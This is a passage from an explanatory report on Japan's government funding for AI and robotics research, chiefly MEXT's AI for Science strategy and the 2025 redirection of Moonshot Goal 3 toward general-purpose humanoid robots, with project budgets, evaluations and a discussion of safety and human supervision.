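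The area on mathematics and information science for next-generation AI, which Takahiro Hara of Osaka University has supervised since 2023, is much closer to research on AI itself. With 72 projects in April 2026, it accounts for about half of the ACT-X projects in the AIP Network Laboratory. It selected its last 30 researchers in 2025 and was not open to applications in 2026. "Cyberinfrastructure for AI Empowered Society", which began in 2024 under Shinji Shimojo of Aomori University, was still accepting them. JST funded 20 of its 63 applicants (32 percent) in 2025, compared with 17 percent in Hara's area.

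### MEXT's turn to AI for science

The ministry's interest has moved toward using AI and robots to change how research is done, which is the subject of a PRESTO area that opened in 2024. Ichiro Takeuchi, whose CREST team developed the statistical tests for deep learning, supervises the area's 21 projects. Those chosen in 2025 include a system that develops photocatalysts on its own, a humanoid laboratory assistant and tiny devices that pick up and release drops of liquid.

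MEXT's six strategic objectives for FY2026 cover quantum science, long-lasting materials, the digital extension of time and space, the senses and cognition, how living things interact with their environment, and nucleic acids. MEXT doesn't name AI in any of them, but AI may still play a large part in some. The PRESTO area on digital time and space, for instance, combines computer simulation with data-driven science.

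*AI for Science の推進に向けた基本的な戦略方針* (2026) summarises the five-year strategy that the ministry adopted in March 2026. The strategy contains 20 actions, many with numerical targets, such as 3,000 examples of AI use in research within three years, 3,000 more people who can use AI at an advanced level in science, and ten times as much shared computing power by FY2030. Action 5, which has no numerical target or deadline, is to strengthen research on AI itself, including basic research, so that scientists have trustworthy AI they can use safely.

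MEXT expanded on Action 5 in a discussion paper for its expert committee on 29 June. It distinguished AI for Science from "Science for AI", which uses scientific knowledge to build better AI, and "Science of AI", which studies what AI systems can do and why, so that people can evaluate, predict and control them. MEXT listed 13 possible topics for the last two, including interpretability, abilities that emerge as models grow, the measurement of capabilities, controllability, and safety and alignment. These topics are much closer to current AI safety research than anything in the 2020 objective.

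The paper is a draft, however, and doesn't commit money or create a programme. MEXT says the numbering of the topics is not a ranking. It asks the committee what Japan is good at, which topics the state should support and what to do first. It warns that AI research priorities now change within months, and suggests reviewing technology development often and supporting basic research steadily. CREST's long grants are better suited to basic research.

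Existing programmes already cover some of the listed topics. CRONOS, a JST programme for information and communications research, covers AI evaluation and auditing, benchmarks and autonomous agents. Its budget for FY2026 is 2 billion yen, up from 1.3 billion, and it can take on 14 new projects. RIKEN's AIP Center reorganised in April 2026 and put 17 of its teams into a division for the mathematics of machine learning. The division's subjects include learning reliably from poor data.

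In July, MEXT described two new AI for Science programmes, ARiSE and SPReAD. ARiSE offers large grants, while SPReAD offers up to 5 million yen for about six months to researchers in any field who want to try AI. SPReAD drew more than 15,000 applications, and MEXT collected complaints about it, including its 2.9 percent success rate and use of random selection.

The July paper listed no comparable programme for "Science of AI". A CREST or PRESTO area on alignment or interpretability would normally need a suitable strategic objective first. The FY2027 objectives are the first that could draw on the June discussion.

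## What is Moonshot Goal 3, and why does it now fund humanoid robots?

Yasuo Kuniyoshi, who supervised the first ACT-X area on AI, now runs Moonshot Goal 3, a much larger programme. It aims to produce robots by 2050 that learn for themselves and live alongside people. In its first five years it funded care robots, robot scientists and machines to explore the Moon, but it now concentrates on humanoids.

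The government keeps more control over a Moonshot goal than over a CREST or PRESTO area. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which the prime minister chairs, sets the goal. MEXT then writes a research concept describing the work that should lead to it. A Program Director runs the research for the goal and chooses the Project Managers, who each design and lead one project.

The director treats the projects as a portfolio, and can add projects, make them compete or work together, and stop the weakest. A strategy meeting of officials, academics and business people approves how the money is broadly divided, according to the Cabinet Office's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度に係る戦略推進会議の進め方等について*. In the fifth year, the council decides whether the goal should continue. No goal can run for more than ten years, as the Cabinet Office's *CSTI５年目評価における付帯事項への対応について* (2026) explains.

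Goal 3 began in December 2020 with four projects under the roboticist Toshio Fukuda. A second call in 2022 added seven more, partly to strengthen work on the Moon and other difficult environments (福田, 2024). Three of the seven ended in FY2023. JST's *令和5年度プロジェクト事後評価について（目標３）* records that a review stopped projects early that year.

### The original targets

The government adopted Goal 3 on 23 January 2020 as one of six Moonshot goals and planned to spend more than 100 billion yen on the programme over five years, according to Jiji Press' *政府、2050年までにAIロボ開発 「ムーンショット目標」を選定* (2020). The Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3* lists three targets for 2050, each with a milestone for 2030.

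| By 2050 | By 2030 |
|---|---|
| Robots that people feel comfortable with, that are at least as physically able as humans and that grow with them through life | Over 90% of people feel comfortable with the robots under certain conditions |
| Robots that make scientific discoveries on their own | Robots that help to find scientific principles and solutions for specific problems |
| Robots that judge and act for themselves where people can hardly work | Robots that operate unattended under human supervision in specific circumstances |

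The 90 percent target was the only one with a number, and it measured whether people felt comfortable with robots. People might feel comfortable with a robot that was unsafe. Aizawa's CREST teams had to resolve the same confusion between trust and trustworthiness.

In the Japanese wording of the goal, these robots will come about through the "co-evolution" (共進化) of AI and robots, a term the official English version leaves out. In MEXT's *R&D concept of "Realization of AI robots that autonomously learn"* (2020), the robot's sensors feed information to the AI, the AI learns from it and decides what to do, and the robot moves accordingly. Better bodies should therefore lead to better AI, and vice versa.

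Some researchers applied the term "co-evolution" to humans and robots. Kanako Harada's project on laboratory robots had the English title *Co-evolution of Human and AI-Robots to Expand Science Frontiers*. *Envisioning a Future of Human-Robot Co-living*, a Goal 3 forum at IROS 2024, described humans and robots evolving together until humanity reached a new stage, which is a much bigger claim than the goal makes. Fukuda told the council's members in April 2025 that technical reviewers had found the programme's vocabulary hard to follow and suggested a more concrete image, such as Astro Boy, the robot hero of Japanese comics.

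### Three projects from the first phase

The figures below come mainly from Fukuda's report to the council, *目標3【CSTI 5年目評価】* (福田, 2025), and the budgets from JST's *令和7年度プログラム外部評価（中間評価）について（目標3）*.

Shigeki Sugano of Waseda University had 4.17 billion yen to develop AIREC, a single robot for housework, heavy lifting and personal care. In one experiment it helped a person sit up in bed, estimating how the person's state was changing and adjusting its movements and conversation to match. The team also demonstrated the robot moving someone into a wheelchair, putting on socks, and pouring and stirring soup. AIREC uses deep predictive learning, in which a neural network learns from a few demonstrations to predict what the robot will sense next, and corrects the movement as the real readings arrive. JST praised its high success rate but did not publish the figure. The robot was still too big and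 heavy for ordinary use, and Fukuda wrote that the hardware had advanced further than the AI.

Kanako Harada of the University of Tokyo had 2.71 billion yen for robots that do laboratory science. Her team built a loop in which AI proposes a hypothesis, a robot tests it, and the AI analyses the results and proposes another. The team was looking for biostimulants, substances that help plants grow or withstand stress, and for better growth media. Plants grew 24 percent more in a medium that the AI robot found than in one that scientists found. A microscope task that took a scientist 30 hours took the robot one or two minutes.

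Fukuda also reported that the robot found good materials 60 times as efficiently as scientists, who find two to four in every 1,000 candidates. The robot found two in seven, which would make it about 70 to 140 times as efficient, but seven candidates are too few to give a reliable ratio. The robot's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 71 percent. The system also worked only for particular experiments, and extending it to others remained a problem.

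Keiji Nagatani of the University of Tsukuba had 2.79 billion yen to develop robots that respond to disasters. His team concentrated on landslides that block rivers, where water builds up behind the debris and may burst through. Drones would survey the site, then construction robots would move earth and install drainage pumps. The team built a mock blocked river at Kyushu University, and several machines moved earth together without a driver. However, the team gave up its work on a lunar base and could not afford to develop the three-tonne digger it had planned.

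In September 2025 Fukuda and the programme's advisers graded the eight remaining projects. According to JST's *令和7年度プロジェクト外部評価（事後評価）について（目標３）*, they gave AIREC and four others an S, for results beyond expectations. Harada's project received an A and Nagatani's a B, because some of the work had not got past identifying the problems.

The outside experts who evaluated the programme as a whole were less impressed. They found good results in individual projects but little that connected them, and doubted that the teams had taken up Fukuda's idea of co-evolution. They concluded overall that part of the path to the milestones was unclear or that expected results had not appeared. The two evaluations are compatible, since a project can achieve good results without contributing much to a common robot, but Fukuda was also grading projects he had directed.

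### Why the government changed course

At the council members' hearing in April 2025, JST said that Goal 3 would meet its 2025 milestones but that its 2020 plan needed fundamental revision. Language models had made it much easier for robots to interpret instructions, and companies in the United States, Europe and China were investing hundreds of billions of yen in humanoids. According to the minutes, experts at an earlier strategy meeting had warned that Japan faced growing competition from Nvidia, Tesla and China, and that even its lead in factory robots was at risk.

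Fukuda replied that foreign humanoids mostly repeated what Honda's ASIMO had done years before, and that few of them touched people. JST made the same point when it proposed concentrating on contact with people, fine handwork and adapting to individual preferences. One council member, the chemist Hiroaki Suga, had asked ChatGPT how Japan compared with other countries. It rated Japan strong in hardware but behind in software and short of start-ups. Suga noted that each team was doing both hardware and software, and said JST had to rebuild the teams so that specialists in each worked together.

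The council explained the new direction in *ムーンショット型研究開発制度５年目評価について（目標３）* (2025). It said that Japan needs robots because its workforce is shrinking and its population is ageing, and that Japan already has an advantage in making them. It said the robots should be humanoid because people designed tools, objects and buildings for human bodies. MEXT made the same argument in its draft of the revised research concept (2025).

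The draft also compares AI research by country. Japan ranks ahead of both the United States and China in only one of nine fields, cognitive developmental robotics, which studies how a robot might acquire abilities as a child does. Research in that field is declining in the other two countries. The decline may give Japan an opening, or it may mean that American and Chinese researchers have found other methods more promising.

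The council approved the change on 28 November 2025, at a 25-minute meeting that also decided the future of three other Moonshot goals. JST had already been accepting applications for the new Goal 3 for a month, according to the timetable in its March 2026 presentation on the new call.

### Kuniyoshi's programme

The council kept the three targets for 2050 but replaced the three for 2030 with two new ones. The first is to develop a prototype humanoid that can complete a series of tasks at a particular kind of site, with human assistance, and that private investors would be willing to fund. The second is to establish the foundations for a humanoid that can cope with any situation.

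Kuniyoshi, who became director in December 2025, told applicants in *Moonshot Goal3 PD's policy* that the aim was "true general-purpose autonomy", meaning a robot that can do whatever a person can and adapt quickly to new work. Today's humanoids usually need more training or adjustment whenever the task changes.

Kuniyoshi gave dressing someone as an example of the level expected by 2030. When a person says "please dress", the robot takes clothes from a drawer, spreads them out, undoes the buttons, helps the person into them and fastens the buttons again. Applicants have to specify the conditions, such as the types of clothing, how they are folded and the person's posture. They must also specify disturbances, such as clothes in the wrong place, a sleeve turned inside out or a button that comes undone. The robot succeeds if the person still ends up dressed, which requires it to understand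 the purpose of the task. Kuniyoshi did not want proposals that simply trained a robot on each movement many times.

This is a better test than asking whether people feel comfortable, but it is lenient because applicants choose their own tasks and disturbances. In a July 2026 report to the strategy meeting (國吉, 2026), Kuniyoshi set the standard for 2028: robots must complete at least one task that robots could not do before, despite some disturbance. By 2030, a prototype must handle at least two kinds of work in real settings, with human assistance. Two kinds of work fall far short of everything a person can do, and neither target limits how much the person may help.

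JST (2026) announced the new projects on 15 May. It chose 14 of 53 applications (26 percent), a much higher success rate than CREST's. The budget caps come from Kuniyoshi's call.

| Class | Applications | Chosen | Cap per project | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated: a complete robot and its AI | 11 | 3 | 3 billion yen | 9 billion yen |
| Specialized: either the AI or the body | 23 | 4 | 1 billion yen | 4 billion yen |
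| Elemental: new basic ideas | 19 | 7 | 100 million yen | 0.7 billion yen |

The direct costs can therefore reach 13.7 billion yen, or about 93 million dollars at the rate in JST's call with the NSF. Actual budgets may be lower, and Kuniyoshi warned applicants not to enlarge their plans just to reach the cap. The 11 first-phase projects cost 26.3 billion yen. That figure probably includes overheads, but adding 30 percent for overheads would raise the new maximum to only 17.8 billion yen. An integrated project can still receive six times as much as the largest CREST grant.

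Tetsuya Ogata of Waseda has taken over AIREC, which must be able to change an adult's nappy by 2030, a task that combines turning, cleaning and dressing the person. Kento Kawaharazuka of the University of Tokyo is developing humanoids that learn from people and teach one another, and will test them on moving house and unfamiliar housework. Kensuke Harada of the University of Osaka is building a humanoid for construction sites and factories, where it will attach loads to cranes and do inspections.

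Among the specialized projects, Sho Sakaino's team wants a robot to start a new job on the day it first sees the job demonstrated. Mitsuhiro Hayashibe's team is building a farm robot that can harvest and prune, and Jun Morimoto's humanoids will learn to take things apart and ride a skateboard.

JST will review the projects in the first half of FY2028 and may change any of their plans or budgets. The elemental projects end in November 2028 unless the review extends them.

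### Safety and human control

In JST's *AI robots becoming partners that support life* (2022), Fukuda said that people make an error about twice in every 100 attempts and that society would never accept this rate from robots. Fukuda wanted 99.9999 percent safety, or one failure in a million attempts, which is 20,000 times lower than the human rate. Fukuda also said that robots must be able to tell right from wrong, and that experts were discussing robot inspections similar to those for cars. The 2030 targets adopted in 2025 contain no safety figure.

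In the first phase, JST brought in four outside experts for a study group on ethical, legal and social issues. They met with each project's team twice, and JST published a version of their report in FY2025. For the new phase, Kuniyoshi required work on these issues from integrated projects, which receive most of the money, but not from the other two classes of project.

Kenjiro Tadakuma's project at the University of Osaka is the one most directly concerned with safety. Robots usually avoid hurting people by sensing danger and stopping, which fails if the sensor or the software fails. Tadakuma wants the hand and arm to be safe because of how they are built. In an underactuated hand, a few motors drive many joints through mechanical links, so a finger that meets resistance can give way while the others keep closing, without a computer having to detect the problem first. The arm is also supposed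 to yield when pushed sideways while still supporting a load from below, because a care robot has to be strong as well as gentle.

According to JST's *Moonshot Goal 3*, the design should make dangerous forces less likely even when the control system malfunctions or the robot makes a mistake while learning. It would not prevent other kinds of mistakes, such as handing someone the wrong medicine. Tadakuma has to demonstrate the principle by 2028 with at most 100 million yen, less than 1 percent of the programme's funding ceiling.

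Several other projects deal with physical safety or comfort. Yoshinobu Kawahara of the University of Osaka is working on movements that stay stable after an unexpected bump. Chihiro Nakagawa of Osaka Metropolitan University will use virtual reality to find out when people on a pavement feel frightened or obstructed by a passing robot.

None of the 14 projects is mainly about ensuring that an autonomous robot pursues the aims its users intended, or that users can interrupt it when it doesn't. MEXT does ask for robots that take ethics into account, and Sakaino's will accept spoken corrections, but those corrections are meant to help the robots finish the job. The council also deleted the only target that mentioned human supervision, and the new target mentions human assistance (支援) instead. Someone assisting a robot helps it along but doesn't necessarily watch for mistakes, as a supervisor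 would. The change may only be one of wording, but Morimoto's robots will decide for themselves what to try next, so somebody will have to work out how to supervise them.

Kuniyoshi may add some of this later. The July report proposed new themes if more money became available, including the safety and trustworthiness of the whole system, AI that responds to people's values, and robots that can make their own decisions when they lose contact with their operators. Robots like these would make reliable safeguards more important. Later that month, the Cabinet Office wrote that extra funds would go to new themes, more prototypes and more AI researchers, but it didn't name the themes.

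### People with more than one role

The researchers who run JST's robotics grants also advise Goal 3 or receive money from it. Ogata supervises the CREST area on AI in the physical world and leads AIREC. Tatsuya Harada, who supervises the matching PRESTO area, advises Goal 3 and helped review its applications. Yoshinobu Kawahara supervises the PRESTO area on digital time and space. Kuniyoshi presents the overlap as a way to coordinate the programmes, and it probably helps prevent duplication.

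It also puts people in a position to judge one another. Koh Hosoda won a CREST grant in Ogata's area in 2025 and then served on the panel that reviewed the Goal 3 applications, including Ogata's. Kawaharazuka, who won one of the three largest grants, works at the University of Tokyo research centre that Kuniyoshi directs. The usual safeguard is for reviewers to step aside when they have a close connection to an applicant. JST's announcement names the reviewers but does not mention conflicts of interest or whether anyone stepped aside. None of this is evidence of favouritism, and some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field.

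### Is the humanoid focus a good bet?

The labour shortage is a strong argument for robots but a weaker one for humanoids. A robot with legs and hands can use stairs, doors and tools without anyone rebuilding the workplace. But many care homes and factories have flat floors, where wheels are simpler and more stable than legs. Kuniyoshi's portfolio includes both wheeled and two-legged robots.

The market is also at an early stage. A survey in Kuniyoshi's report counted 6,624 humanoids shipped for entertainment in 2025, 1,962 for guiding visitors and 1,656 for manufacturing. It counted none for care, homes or farms, where Japan hopes to use them. The survey forecasts a market of $8.8 trillion in 2050, which would require the market to grow 41.5 percent a year for 25 years.

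The change meant abandoning some work. Robots that make scientific discoveries remain an official target for 2050, but they no longer have a 2030 target or a project of their own. The two lunar projects that ran to the end of the first phase cost a total of 7.5 billion yen. Both received an S grade, but neither has a successor in Goal 3. Fukuda suggested that companies or other government programmes could take over such work, which is plausible for laboratory robots, given how much MEXT wants to spend on AI for science.

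The outside evaluators and the council also wanted somewhat different things. The evaluators thought some first-phase projects had aimed too much at immediate business uses and should have done more fundamental research for 2050. A day after the evaluators' final meeting, the council asked for a prototype that could attract private investment by 2030. Kuniyoshi's three classes of project are a reasonable attempt to meet both demands, although nearly all the money goes to the larger projects that have to produce working robots.

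Goal 3 can't outspend its foreign competitors, so it is trying a different method. American companies train robots largely in simulation, and Chinese companies collect huge numbers of examples by having people operate robots remotely. Kuniyoshi's teams want robots to learn from touch and a small amount of on-site experience. If this succeeds, Japan could have robots that adapt to a particular care home without needing an enormous training budget. But the companies' robots might become just as adaptable through more data and computing before Goal 3 has a prototype to sell.
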